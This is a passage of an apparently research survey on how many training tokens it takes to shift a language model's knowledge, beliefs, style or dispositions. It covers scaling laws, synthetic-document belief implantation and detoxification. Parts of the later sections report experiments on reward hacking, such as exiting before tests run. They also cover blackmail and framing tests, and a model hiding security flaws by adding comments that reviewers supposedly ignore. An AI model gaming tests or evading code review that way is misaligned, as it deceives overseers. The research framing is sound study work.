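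Specialist fields have less text. The ChipNeMo chip-design models were trained on 23.1 billion tokens, about 1.2% of the number used to pretrain their base model, Llama 2. Faroz gives 23.9 billion, about 8% of the original pretraining, for FinPythia, a financial version of Pythia 6.9B. FinPythia's average accuracy on financial tasks was 8.3 points higher than the original model's. These token counts are the amounts developers chose to use, and comparing one model before and after training can't establish whether half as many would have been enough.

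Recent budgets for coding agents, which run commands and edit files to complete programming tasks, are often larger still. *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (Singhal, Jennings and colleagues, 2026) lists trillions of tokens for Qwen3-Coder-Next, about 1.55 trillion for GLM-5 and about 150 billion for Kimi-Dev. Only 160 billion of GLM-5's tokens were software-engineering data. daVinci-Dev matched Kimi-Dev's performance with fewer than half as many tokens by using text laid out like an agent's sequence of actions.

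### Coding agents after 100 to 500 billion tokens

Singhal and colleagues also ran one of the clearest dose experiments in this area, training NVIDIA's Nemotron 3.5 Lightning, a 30-billion-parameter model, for another 500 billion tokens. They then instruction-tuned the base model and four checkpoints from the run, each on the same 100 billion tokens. The tests all measure how often the finished agent completes a task, which is a repair to real software in the three SWE-bench tests and a command-line task in Terminal-Bench.

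| Midtraining tokens | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Multilingual | SWE-bench Pro | Terminal-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.7 | 55.8 | 32.0 | 22.6 |
| 100 billion | 64.1 | 57.4 | 34.9 | 22.5 |
| 200 billion | 64.3 | 59.7 | 35.8 | 21.4 |
| 300 billion | 63.5 | 62.0 | 36.3 | 24.9 |
| 500 billion | 64.5 | 62.8 | 35.5 | 23.6 |

On SWE-bench Verified, the model made 3.4 points of its 3.8-point gain in the first 100 billion tokens. On SWE-bench Multilingual, which covers more programming languages, it made only 1.6 points of a 7-point gain in that time and was still improving when training ended. Each result comes from a single run, and Singhal and colleagues warn that differences of one or two points may be noise. They also did not train a comparison model on replay data alone.

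The token counts in the table overstate the dose, because a fifth of the text was replay and only a tenth was agent traces, which are records of an AI agent working through a task. In a 100-billion-token experiment on an earlier checkpoint, the score on SWE-bench Verified after instruction tuning was 59.7% without midtraining, 60.5% with midtraining but no traces, and 63.5% with the full mix. So about 10 billion tokens of traces accounted for 3 of the 3.8 points gained.

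When training on the agent's traces, Singhal and colleagues left tool output, such as test logs, out of the loss. Including it lowered the score after an earlier version of their instruction tuning from 37.8% to 27.5%. A count of target tokens can therefore include text that hinders the intended change.

The model needed far less text to learn a narrow skill. In one test, the model had to work out the final state of a file from its edit history. After 10 billion tokens of training, half of them edit histories, it reproduced 29.8% of files exactly, compared with 1.3% after a run of the same length without edit histories. The 500-billion-token run included three times as many tokens of edit histories, about 15 billion, but did no better, at 26.8%. Edit histories made up 3% of that run instead of 50%, though the two runs also started from different checkpoints.

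A larger Nemotron model, with 120 billion parameters, gained mainly on DeepSWE, a test of long programming tasks. After 280 billion tokens of midtraining, it scored 6 points higher than the base model when both were then instruction-tuned on 33 billion tokens, and 4 points higher when both were tuned on 100 billion. After the longer tuning, it scored 2 points lower than the base model on SWE-bench Pro.

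### Diminishing returns after 8 trillion tokens

In *Reuse, Don't Retrain*, Parmar, Satheesh and colleagues (2024) took the 15-billion-parameter Nemotron model from the discussion of annealing, which had already seen 8 trillion tokens, and trained it on 100 billion, 300 billion or 1 trillion more. Almost all of this text came from the original pretraining sources. The only addition was a 2.8-billion-token set of questions and answers.

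| Added tokens | MMLU | HellaSwag | HumanEval | MGSM | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.3 | 80.4 | 31.1 | 24.9 | 48.9 |
| 100 billion | 63.0 | 81.9 | 31.7 | 43.6 | 55.0 |
| 300 billion | 63.8 | 82.2 | 32.3 | 46.1 | 56.1 |
| 1 trillion | 65.3 | 82.4 | 34.1 | 45.5 | 56.8 |

The average rose by 6.1 points over the first 100 billion tokens, 1.1 over the next 200 billion and 0.7 over the last 700 billion. Parmar and colleagues suspect that the longer runs gained less because they repeated the same documents more often.

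The results on separate tests suggest another explanation, which is that the average levelled off largely because scores on one test did. MGSM, a test of school mathematics in several languages, accounts for about three quarters of the first 6.1 points, and the model had stopped improving on it by 300 billion tokens. On MMLU (exam-style knowledge) and HumanEval, the last 700 billion tokens added more than the previous 200 billion. The gain on MMLU rose even per doubling of the budget, from about 0.5 to 0.9 points. A budget based on the average would therefore be too small for someone who wanted to improve the model's knowledge.

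The choice of text mattered more than adding tokens to the longest runs. In one 300-billion-token run, questions and answers made up a tenth of the last 50 billion tokens, or about 5 billion in all. The average score was 54.3%, compared with 51.5% for the original mix alone. When questions and answers made up a tenth of the whole run, the average was only 53.4%, although this used about 30 billion tokens of them and nearly eleven passes over the same questions. In the trillion-token run, Parmar and colleagues replaced the other text in the final phase with documents similar to the questions, which raised the average by 1.1 points, more than the last 700 billion tokens had.

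### The critical-mixture-ratio law

Scaling laws are fitted formulas that let a developer predict the results of a long run from shorter ones. In *CMR Scaling Law*, Gu, Yang and colleagues (2024) studied how much specialist text a run can contain before the model gets worse at everything else. They pretrained four models, with 460 million to 3.1 billion parameters, on 200 billion tokens of Chinese, English and code. They then continued training each model on 20 billion tokens, with financial text making up between an eighth and all of the mix.

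For each model and share, they fitted the change in loss since the start of the continued run:

$$\Delta L_{\text{domain}}(T) = a_1 T^{s_1} + b_1,$$

$$\Delta L_{\text{general}}(T) = a_2 T^{s_2} + a_3 T^{s_3} + b_2.$$

$T$ is the length of the run in units of 200 million tokens. Each exponent $s$ sets how quickly its term flattens, each $a$ sets the size of the term, and each $b$ shifts the whole curve up or down. Loss on financial text falls throughout, so one power of $T$ is enough to fit it. Loss on general text first rises and then falls in many of the runs, so fitting it takes two powers.

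The critical mixture ratio is the largest share of financial text at which the general loss has stopped rising by the end of the run, provided that it is no more than 0.05 above its starting value. Gu and colleagues fitted this ratio as another power law,

$$R_{\text{critical}} = a_4 T^{s_4} + b_3.$$

For a run of 20 billion tokens, the formula gives a share of new text of 29.8% for the smallest model and 47.8% for the largest. The smallest model's share rises to 36.7% when the new text is academic papers, which made up about a tenth of its pretraining text. A model can therefore take more new text in one run if it resembles the text the model was pretrained on.

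The loss formulas fit closely within the range of the data. Gu and colleagues predicted the loss on financial text for a mixture with 25% financial data from runs at other shares, with errors of at most 0.05%. Extrapolating the formula for the critical ratio is riskier. For the smallest model, the published coefficients ($a_4 = 0.225$, $s_4 = 0.269$ and $b_3 = -0.481$) give a critical ratio above 100% for runs longer than about 217 billion tokens and below zero for runs shorter than about 3.4 billion, which include most experiments on dispositions.

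### How much each doubling lowers the loss

The financial-loss formula has published coefficients too. For the 460-million-parameter model and a mix that is one eighth financial text, it is

$$\Delta L_{\text{domain}}(T) = 0.720\,T^{-0.0834} - 0.812.$$

At the end of a 20-billion-token run, $T$ is 100, and the formula gives a fall of 0.322. The table works backwards from there.

| Tokens in the run | Financial tokens | Total fall in loss | Fall from the last doubling |
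|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 billion | 0.31 billion | 0.229 | – |
| 5 billion | 0.63 billion | 0.262 | 0.033 |
| 10 billion | 1.25 billion | 0.293 | 0.031 |
| 20 billion | 2.5 billion | 0.322 | 0.029 |

Each doubling of the token count lowers the loss by about 0.03, so the model assigns roughly 3% more probability to the correct next token, on a geometric average. Each reduction is about 94% as large as the one before. The reduction per token shrinks much faster. The first 2.5 billion tokens lower the loss by 0.229, and the last 10 billion lower it by only 0.029.

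In many of the other fits, the exponent is so close to zero that the power law is practically a logarithm. When half the training text is financial, for example, the formula is $227.07\,T^{-0.00023} - 227.24$, so each doubling of tokens within the range of the data lowers the loss by about 0.036. Taken literally, the formula implies that the loss could eventually fall by 227, although it started at about 1.9 and can't go below zero. The fit describes runs of up to 20 billion tokens well, but it can't be used to predict where the improvement ends.

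The same experiments help to decide whether to measure dose by target tokens or by their share of the run. If the smallest model reads 5 billion tokens of financial text, they could be a quarter of a 20-billion-token run, half of a 10-billion-token run or all of a 5-billion-token run. Gu and colleagues' measurements and fits put the financial loss at about 1.556, 1.548 and 1.545 respectively, so the number of financial tokens almost determines the loss. This holds for loss on financial text at shares of a quarter or more. The edit-history result shows that a skill can behave differently at a share of 3%.

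### The D-CPT law

Que, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *D-CPT Law*, put model size, run length and share into a single formula. "D-CPT" stands for domain-specific continual pretraining. If $N$ is the number of parameters, $D$ the tokens in the continued run and $r$ the share of the kind of text on which the loss is measured, then

$$L(N,D,r) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B\,r^{\eta}}{D^{\beta}} + \frac{C}{(r+\epsilon)^{\gamma}}.$$

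The remaining letters are constants, which Que and colleagues fitted separately for each domain.

- $E$ is the loss that would remain with an unlimited model and unlimited text.
- $A/N^{\alpha}$ is the part that a larger model removes.
- $B\,r^{\eta}/D^{\beta}$ is the part that a longer run removes. It grows with $r$ because each extra token helps more when more of the mix is relevant.
- $C/(r+\epsilon)^{\gamma}$ is the part that a higher share removes. The small constant $\epsilon$, usually about 0.1, keeps this term finite when the share is zero.

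The formula was fitted to runs of up to 26 billion tokens on three Qwen1.5 models, with 0.5, 1.8 and 4 billion parameters, using nine data mixes. The domains were code, mathematics, law, chemistry, music and medicine. The average $R^2$ on specialist text was 0.980.

The formula was fitted to part of the data and tested on the rest. On specialist text, $R^2$ was 0.972 for held-out shares, 0.952 for a held-out model size and 0.913 for held-out run lengths. In mathematics, it was 0.84 for held-out run lengths. The formula is least accurate for run lengths, which matter most for a token budget. A variant for new domains uses the loss early in a run and how quickly it is falling. Its average $R^2$ was 0.861 on two domains left out of the fit.

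Que and colleagues tested the formula on music by fitting it to runs with less than 2 billion music tokens, then using it to choose the best share of music for a run with 5 billion. It chose 73.2% and predicted a loss of 0.7328, close to the actual 0.7309. But the choice of share mattered little, which is consistent with the financial results. With the same 5 billion music tokens, every share from 20% to 80% gave a loss between 0.731 and 0.750.

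The formula fails when general text is a very small share of the mix, because it can only produce a falling loss. In runs made up mostly of legal text, the loss on general text fell during training if general text made up more than a tenth of the mix, but rose if it made up 5% or less. Que and colleagues found a turning point somewhere between 0% and 10% in all six domains, but did not pursue it because developers rarely want such small shares.

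Small shares matter for dispositions because a developer might add documents about honesty as only 1% of a continued pretraining run, and the D-CPT law is unreliable in that range. The reversal arises when the rest of the mix pushes the model away from a type of text, as legal text pushed it away from general text. Ordinary web pages may not push the model away from honesty in the same way, so a 1% share might still work.

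### The transfer law

How much target text does pretraining save? Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Laws for Transfer*, trained some models only on Python code and others first on 24 billion characters of English text and then on Python. They worked out how much additional Python a model of the same size would have needed from scratch to reach the same loss as a pretrained one. They call this amount the effective data transferred, $D_T$, and found that

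$$D_T = k\,D_F^{\alpha}\,N^{\beta},$$

where $D_F$ is the amount of Python that the pretrained model was trained on, in characters, and $N$ is the number of parameters. For English to Python, $k$ is 19,000, $\alpha$ is 0.18 and $\beta$ is 0.38.

With these values, a model with 40 million parameters trained on 300,000 characters of Python has a $D_T$ of about 142 million characters, or 475 times the amount of Python it was trained on. Hernandez and colleagues measured a ratio of about 1,000 in this case, so the formula is off by a factor of two, although it fits the overall trend well. Doubling the Python raises $D_T$ by only 13%. Making the model ten times as large raises $D_T$ about as much as using a hundred times as much Python.

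When half the pretraining text was code in other languages, $k$ rose to 210,000 and $\alpha$ fell to 0.096. Such a model has already learned much more of what it needs, so it gains less from each extra character of Python. If dispositions work similarly, a base model pretrained on a lot of text about honest assistants will need few new documents to act like one, and more documents will add little.

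The law held over four orders of magnitude in model size and three in the amount of Python, but only when Python was scarce. When it was plentiful, small pretrained models ended up worse than models trained from scratch, an effect Hernandez and colleagues call ossification. They didn't rule out that better training settings would prevent this. They tested only Python as a target, and their smallest runs ended before the learning rate had finished warming up.

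Their formula has no term for the length of pretraining. *An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer* (2024) uses one that does:

$$L(p,f) = \left(G + A\,p^{-\alpha}\right) f^{-\beta} + E.$$

Here $p$ is the number of pretraining tokens plus one, $f$ is the amount of fine-tuning data, and the other letters are constants. As pretraining gets longer, the term with $A$ shrinks and the bracket approaches $G$. For a model already pretrained on trillions of tokens, another trillion should hardly change the effect of a given amount of new text. This is another reason to doubt that the new text's share of all training is a good measure of dose.

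Either transfer law is hard to apply to a disposition because it relies on a comparison with training from scratch. That comparison makes sense for Python, which a model can learn from Python alone. But a model trained from scratch on a few million tokens about honest assistants could barely write a sentence, so it would have no honesty to measure.

### Why smooth loss need not mean smooth choices

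All of these laws describe loss. Gu and colleagues justify this by citing research in which loss correlates strongly with task performance, but they tested no tasks themselves. The curve for a model's choices may look different, for at least three reasons.

The first is mathematical. Suppose a base model picks a deceptive option with probability $p$, and training lowers the log-odds, $z = \ln\left(p/(1-p)\right)$, by the same amount with each doubling of the dose. The probability is then

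$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

If the model starts at 95% and each doubling lowers $z$ by 0.5, the rate changes as follows.

| Doublings of the dose | Log-odds | Chance of the deceptive option |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.94 | 95% |
| 2 | 1.94 | 87% |
| 4 | 0.94 | 72% |
| 6 | −0.06 | 49% |
| 8 | −1.06 | 26% |
| 10 | −2.06 | 11% |

The log-odds fall by the same amount with each doubling, but the rate falls by 8 percentage points over the first two doublings and by 23 over the fifth and sixth. With the same change in log-odds, a model that starts at 5% would drop by only 3 points after two doublings. If the test counts only the more likely letter, the answer stays the same for five doublings and then flips. Averaging over many questions hides this sudden change only if their starting points are spread out.

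The second reason is that the loss averages over every token in a document, and very few of those tokens decide a choice. Documents in Tice and colleagues' synthetic set average 740 tokens, and in one of that length a single word might reveal whether the AI system tells the truth. If the model's probability for that word rises from 5% to 95%, its loss on the word falls by 2.94, but its average loss on the document falls by only 0.004. That is about an eighth of the drop from one doubling of financial text. A disposition could therefore reverse completely without a visible change in the loss curve. The loss could also fall a long way because the model is learning vocabulary, even if its choices stay the same.

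A model may predict a kind of text better without being able to use what it has learned. Faroz trained a 125-million-parameter model on educational web pages, and its final training loss was 2.12 after 400 million tokens and 2.03 after 1 billion. Its MMLU score rose from 23.0% to 24.9% over the whole experiment, which he describes as an 8.1% improvement, but both scores are below the 25% expected from guessing among four options.

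The coding experiment shows a similar mismatch between loss and benchmark gains. On held-out repositories, the Nemotron model's loss fell from 0.238 to 0.228 bits per byte over the first 100 billion tokens and to 0.217 by 500 billion, two nearly equal drops. On SWE-bench Verified, the finished agent gained 3.4 points from the first 100 billion tokens and 0.4 from the next 400 billion. Singhal and colleagues concluded that such measures didn't track results after instruction tuning closely enough to guide their decisions, and used short tuning runs instead.

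### What a dose law for a disposition would take

None of this rules out a law for dispositions, but a researcher would need to fit it to choices. The log-odds of the two options would be a better outcome than the percentage, for the reason in the table. The formula should also give no change at a dose of zero, which rules out the financial power law as it stands, since it goes to infinity there. One candidate is the dose-response curve from pharmacology,

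$$\Delta z(D) = M\,\frac{D^{h}}{D^{h} + D_{50}^{h}},$$

where $D$ is the number of target tokens, $M$ is the largest possible shift, $D_{50}$ is the dose that produces half of it, and $h$ sets how sharply the shift sets in. $D_{50}$ would be a convenient way to state a token budget, because it doesn't depend on the smallest shift that a particular test can detect.

Fitting three constants requires more doses than the few tested in existing experiments on values. A reasonable design would use seven, from 1 million to 1 billion target tokens, each about three times the last. Each dose needs its own run with a complete learning-rate schedule, because a checkpoint from the middle of a longer run is saved before the learning rate has finished decaying. Each dose also needs an arm trained only on replay data, an arm trained on documents with the opposite values, and about three seeds.

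That makes 63 runs for one model size. If half of every run is replay, they total about 26 billion tokens, roughly the length of one of Que and colleagues' longest runs. The researchers could fit the curve to doses of up to 100 million tokens and check it against the results at 300 million and 1 billion. A second set of runs with a target share of 1% or 2% would test whether target tokens remain the right measure when the target documents are sparse.

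The documents may be harder to obtain than the computing time. At 740 tokens each, a billion tokens is about 1.35 million documents about a single disposition, and the opposite arm needs the same number. If the documents become repetitive at the higher doses, the curve will flatten for that reason alone, and the fit will underestimate $M$.

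## Facts and beliefs taught through synthetic documents

It is easier to control how much training text a model sees about a single fact than about a language or a whole subject. An experimenter can invent a claim, for example that bakers heat the oven to 450°F for a cake instead of the usual 350°F, generate documents that support it, and count them. This method, called synthetic document finetuning, has produced one of the few curves showing how what a model treats as true changes with the amount of training text. Most of the studies start from instruction-tuned models, so their token counts may not apply to base models.

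### From an invented world to training text

Wang, Griffin and colleagues (2025), in *Modifying LLM Beliefs with Synthetic Document Finetuning*, describe the usual procedure. They start with a detailed description of a world in which the claim is true, which they call a universe context. A language model condenses this into key facts and then, for each fact, goes through four steps:

1. It lists types of document that might mention the fact, such as textbooks or news articles.
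2. It plans specific documents of each type.
3. It writes several documents from each plan.
4. It revises each document to remove contradictions and leftover placeholders such as "[Name here]".

The model under study then trains on the documents with next-token prediction, as in pretraining. Wang and colleagues usually used 40,000 documents and one pass. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) added an equal number of ordinary web documents and began each synthetic document with a fixed tag, which they left out of the loss. Without these measures, their models brought up the implanted fact in reply to unrelated questions. Researchers have since used the method to teach claims about AI users and descriptions of a model's own values. Kumar and colleagues' model often endorsed the claims about AI users even at a 1% share.

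Wang and colleagues count a model as believing a claim if it consistently behaves in accordance with it. They ask multiple-choice and open questions about the claim, and their strictest test shows the model both the true and the invented description and asks which is more likely. These tests can give different results for the same model. A model trained on documents about an inverse-cube law of gravity used that law to solve a physics problem, but identified it as false when shown both versions. *How can you tell if you've instilled a false belief in your LLM?*, an Alignment Forum post that replicates some of this work, argues that language models have a collection of belief-like tendencies rather than crisp beliefs. The number of tokens needed to instil a belief therefore depends on the test, as it does for a disposition.

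### How many documents one fact takes

Slocum and colleagues trained Llama 3.3 70B Instruct on 500, 2,000, 10,000 or 40,000 documents about one false fact. The documents average about 500 tokens, so these doses are roughly 250,000, 1 million, 5 million and 20 million target tokens. The models typically began to believe the fact between 1 million and 5 million tokens. At 5 million, they usually gave the false answer to direct questions about plausible claims, such as a wrong detail of a recent event or a subtle technical error. Increasing the dose to 20 million strengthened belief in claims that contradict basic knowledge, and it also raised scores on the test that shows the model both the true and false versions of a claim.

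If this model had about as much pretraining as Llama 3.1 8B, which had 15 trillion tokens, then 5 million tokens are one part in 3 million. The probability the model gives a claim before training on the documents is a more useful guide to how many tokens are needed. The researchers measured this as the probability it gave to the false option in multiple-choice questions. Across 24 false facts, this predicted how well the documents would work, with an $r^2$ of nearly 0.6 on most tests. The token budget should therefore be larger for an implausible claim than for a plausible one, even in the same model.

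Model size seems to matter less. Wang and colleagues implanted egregiously false facts in three Claude models of increasing capability and found that the models believed them to roughly the same degree. In every model family they tried, scores on their two tests that set the true and false versions against each other stayed flat or rose with capability. This is evidence against scaling the token budget in proportion to parameter count, at least for isolated facts.

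Repeating documents can replace some of the fresh text. When Slocum and colleagues used fewer distinct documents for the same number of training steps, belief in the more plausible facts barely changed. But belief in one implausible claim, that human reviewers always ignore code below a certain comment, fell from 80% to 50% with about 20 passes over 2,000 documents instead of one pass over 40,000.

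The number of tokens needed also depends on the training method. Both teams mostly used LoRA. When Slocum and colleagues reduced the LoRA rank from 64 to 1, which restricts how the model can change, one pass over the 40,000 documents was much less effective, but ten passes restored strong belief. Wang and colleagues found that training all of Llama's weights implanted egregious facts better than LoRA did. Full continued pretraining might therefore need fewer tokens than the dose curve suggests, depending on the learning rate.

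### Why 500 documents per fact is not a smaller dose

*Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?* (Sutradhar and Roger, 2026) uses 10,000 documents per fact for standard training and 200 to 500 per fact for a new method. The two methods achieve different things, so the 20-fold to 50-fold reduction in documents is not a like-for-like comparison.

Standard training produces a separate model for each fact, and that model needs no reminder of the fact when it answers. The new method trains one model on documents about many facts, with each document preceded by a tag that states its fact. The main run used about 497,000 documents covering 1,025 facts, nearly 50 times as many documents as one standard run. The researchers then put a new false fact, on which the model had trained with no documents, in the tag and checked whether the model treated it as its own knowledge. The model had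 learned to accept whatever the tag contained, so "500 documents per fact" describes its training on other facts, not the amount of training on the fact being tested.

In a smaller experiment on the effect of additional documents, Sutradhar and Roger trained Qwen3-8B, a post-trained chat model, on 40 false facts and tested it on 80 others.

| Documents per training fact | Follows the new fact | Follows it without citing the prompt |
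|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 8% |
| 1 | 44% | 21% |
| 10 | 46% | 21% |
| 100 | 56% | 28% |
| 500 | 57% | 32% |

The number of different facts seems to matter more. With 100 documents per fact, the model followed a new fact on 65% of simple questions after training on 100 facts, and on 86% after training on 10,000. The total number of documents also grew from 10,000 to 1 million, so some of the improvement may come from longer training.

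The standard runs are the ones to compare with Slocum and colleagues' results. The pipeline's target lengths are 110, 280 and 520 words, so if the three were equally common, 10,000 documents would be about 4 million tokens. That is close to the 5 million at which plausible facts took hold in the larger Llama model. The models from the standard runs defended their facts against contradiction better than the prompt-conditioned model did. However, they lost much of their ability to tell real things from invented ones, while their scores on three standard capability benchmarks hardly changed. Arcadia Alignment found a similar mismatch with MMLU.

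### How deep the beliefs go

Slocum and colleagues tested whether their models would use an implanted fact when not asked about it directly. For the claim about cakes, they asked a model to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for commercial bakeries, and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how quickly hot ovens wear out. The models usually reasoned from the implanted fact unless it was egregiously false. Models altered by mechanistic editing, which replaces one fact with another by directly changing selected weights, mostly failed these tests.

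The beliefs also held up under pressure. Telling a model that its recent training contained something false, and that it should reason from first principles, lowered belief only slightly. Most of the beliefs persisted through four turns of debate with another model that pointed out contradictions. Letting Qwen3-32B reason for up to 1,200 tokens before answering made almost no difference. Belief in the egregious facts was again the weakest, especially when the researchers asked the model to find the error in a passage. Wang and colleagues also report that further training on unrelated mathematics did not reduce belief.

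Evidence from the models' activations is more mixed. A probe is a simple classifier that uses a model's activations, in this case to tell true statements from false ones. Slocum and colleagues trained probes on general knowledge, and these classified most implanted claims as true and the facts they replaced as false. In a harder test on Llama 3.1 8B, the team implanted 20 false and 20 true facts and trained probes specifically to separate false statements from true ones, including on topics left out of the probes' training. These probes detected most of the false facts, but missed all the invented events dated after the model's training data ended and three of the five invented events dated before then.

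A successful probe shows that a model can answer as though a claim were true while storing it differently from ordinary knowledge. It doesn't prove that the model disbelieves the claim, because the synthetic documents contain more words for surprise than ordinary web text, and the probe may be detecting traces of those words.

Some features of the documents affected depth much more than others:

- Consistency with the invented world and direct support for the claim helped considerably. Realism mattered much less.
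- Attributing the claim to famous institutions, fictional ones or nobody made no clear difference.
- Variety hardly changed the answers to direct questions, but greatly improved the use of the fact in indirect reasoning. Slocum and colleagues tested this by holding the corpus at 40,000 documents and changing the number of distinct prompts that generated them.

The finding about variety matters for token budgets because a researcher who tests belief only with direct questions could conclude that paraphrases of one description are enough, and would miss most of what varied documents add. Wang and colleagues first reported that revising the documents greatly strengthened belief, but then found that a bug had kept the universe context from the model writing the drafts. After they fixed the bug, revision helped only modestly.

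### Stating a belief and acting on it

A model can pass most of these tests and still learn the wrong lesson from later training. Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, studied reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing the intended task, for example by making a program exit before its tests run. Models that learn this through reinforcement learning can start to misbehave more broadly. Prompts that describe hacking as acceptable during that training can prevent this, and the researchers tested whether training on documents beforehand could prevent it too.

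Researchers trained Llama 3.3 70B Instruct on about 56,000 documents, or 200 million tokens, that presented reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find flaws. This was ten times the largest amount of training data in the curve for single facts. The model then described reward hacking favourably, applied that view to related tasks, and defended it in debate. It also approved more of its own hacking attempts.

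Reinforcement learning on coding problems with faulty tests then taught models to hack almost every time, with or without this preparation. The researchers averaged ten measures of misbehaviour, including attempts at blackmail and framing a colleague. The averages ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 in the four runs that started from the document-trained model, and from 0.25 to 0.36 in the five that started from the original. The documents made this misbehaviour worse, while the prompt prevented it. The documents had already raised misbehaviour on the blackmail test before reinforcement learning, but the gap between the two groups remained when the researchers excluded that test.

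A control experiment trained a model on about 59 million tokens of documents that linked reward hacking with consequentialist ethics, which judges actions by their results. Neither the documents alone nor learning to hack alone substantially raised the rate of consequentialist answers, but the two together did. Documents can thus shape what a model learns later, even when its behaviour shows little change in tests straight after training on them.

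Jose and Stastny conclude that documents can create a new association at this scale but don't easily override an existing one. Their conclusion fits both experiments, but other explanations are possible. A sample document in the paper opens with an old case of reward hacking, presented as a warning about AI, so some of the corpus may have reinforced the link it was meant to weaken. The study also used only one model and one training environment, trained with LoRA, and didn't vary the number of tokens enough to show whether a billion would be enough.

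A model can also act on a claim it identifies as false. Wang and colleagues gave a model a prompt telling it to hide security flaws and implanted the claim that reviewers ignore code marked with certain comments. When asked to compare true and false versions of the claim, the model almost always identified the false one, yet it sometimes added the comments to its code. Stating the claim in the prompt had the same effect, so this is not evidence that changing a model's actions requires a large amount of training.

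### Base models and the EntiGraph benchmark

The clearest dose experiment on knowledge in a base model is *Synthetic Continued Pretraining* (Yang, Band and colleagues, 2024). Its method, EntiGraph, picks out the people, places and ideas in a text and has a language model write about how they relate. This turned a 1.3-million-token collection of articles into 455 million synthetic tokens. When Llama 3 8B was further pretrained on this text, each doubling of the tokens added about the same number of points to its accuracy on questions about the articles, all the way to 455 million. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026), which presents the same experiment, reports that plain rephrasing improved accuracy more slowly, though the researchers stopped generating paraphrases at 38 million tokens.

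| Study | Starting model | Target text |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Several instruction-tuned models | Usually 40,000 documents per fact |
| Slocum and colleagues | Llama 3.3 70B Instruct | 250,000 to 20 million tokens per fact |
| Sutradhar and Roger, standard runs | Qwen3-8B, post-trained | 10,000 documents per fact |
| Jose and Stastny | Llama 3.3 70B Instruct | 200 million tokens for one belief |
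| Yang and colleagues | Llama 3 8B Base | 455 million tokens for a collection of articles |

The token counts per fact from the instruction-tuned models don't apply directly to the EntiGraph experiment. At 5 million tokens per fact, 455 million tokens would cover only 91 facts, and the articles must contain far more than that. Most of those facts don't contradict anything the model has already learned, so they probably take fewer tokens to teach. The multiple-choice questions also test only recall and understanding of the articles, without challenging the model's answers.

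## Style, tone and toxicity

There is good evidence that changing the format of an assistant's answers takes less text than changing its knowledge. The evidence is weaker for abusive language, where models can keep improving over billions of tokens.

### A thousand examples of assistant style

The claim that style is shallow goes back to *LIMA* (2023), in which Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA on 1,000 pairs of prompts and responses. The prompts were varied, but the responses all had the style of a helpful AI assistant. Even at 1,000 tokens per pair, this comes to a million tokens, less than a millionth of the 1.4 trillion in the model's pretraining. According to an expert's answer reproduced in *OpenScholar* (2024), human raters judged the model's responses equal to or better than GPT-4's in 43% of cases.

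Later work has mostly supported the claim for style but narrowed it for everything else. According to *What makes Reasoning Models Different?* (2025), much of the difference between base models and their chat-tuned versions comes from a small set of stylistic tokens, but reasoning may be less superficial. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) isolates the part of alignment that only restyles a model's choice of tokens and adds it to the base model. This was enough for the base model to pass tests of safety and toxicity, but the fully aligned model was still better at school mathematics and at TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods. On that evidence, toxicity, unlike truthfulness, can be grouped with style.

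### Further pretraining on non-toxic text

In *RealToxicityPrompts*, Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) continued pretraining the smallest GPT-2 on about 150,000 web documents from an open copy of GPT-2's training collection, chosen to be either non-toxic or toxic. If the documents were of average length for that collection, roughly 1,100 tokens, one pass was about 165 million tokens.

The researchers sampled 25 short passages per prompt and recorded how often Perspective API, an automatic classifier, rated at least one of them toxic.

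| Model | No prompt | Non-toxic prompts | Toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original GPT-2 | 33% | 48% | 88% |
| After non-toxic text | 9% | 23% | 59% |
| After toxic text | 93% | 77% | 96% |
| After random text with toxicity labels | 26% | 44% | 84% |

Without a prompt, the 25 passages are independent samples, so we can convert these rates into rates per passage. About 1.6% of the original model's passages were toxic, compared with 0.4% after training on non-toxic text and 10% after training on toxic text.

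The last row is the closest to a control. The researchers trained that model on a random sample of documents, each labelled toxic or non-toxic, and prompted it with the non-toxic label. Its toxicity barely fell, so most of the effect in the second row probably came from the choice of text. However, text that wasn't chosen to reduce toxicity can still have some effect. In *UniDetox* (2025), text sampled directly from GPT-2 XL made other models less toxic.

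*Detoxifying Language Models with a Toxic Corpus* (2022) selected documents more strictly, using only the least toxic 2% or 5% of a corpus. On a harder set of prompts, GPT-2's chance of toxic output was close to 40%, and the better of the two models reduced that chance by 27%.

These scores partly measure vocabulary. Gehman and colleagues warn that toxicity detectors rely too heavily on swear words and overrate the toxicity of text that mentions minority groups. A model could therefore improve its score by swearing less while remaining just as hostile. On 100 passages written by GPT-2, Perspective API agreed with the researchers' judgments 80% of the time.

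### Feedback throughout training or only near the end

The best-known comparison of early and late training on tone is now three years old and used a very small model. Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, trained models with 124 million parameters from scratch on 3.32 billion tokens. An automatic classifier scored every sentence for toxicity, and the researchers tried five ways of using the scores:

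- Filtering drops the worst documents and repeats the others to fill the token budget.
- Conditional training puts a marker for "good" or "bad" before each sentence. At test time, the prompt contains the "good" marker.
- Unlikelihood training lowers the probability of the tokens in bad sentences.
- Two forms of weighted regression make the model learn more from text with better scores.

With standard training, the model's output had an average toxicity score of 0.0141, on a scale where 1 means certainly toxic. Conditional training reduced this to 0.0011, about a thirteenth. Toxicity was still falling when training ended. Weighted regression reduced toxicity only slightly.

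They also tried feedback late in training. One set of models trained normally for the first half of the budget, 1.66 billion tokens, and with feedback for the other half. A second set trained normally for 2.97 billion tokens and with feedback for the last tenth of the budget, about 330 million (the paper sometimes rounds this to 300 million). Both feedback stages restarted the learning-rate schedule.

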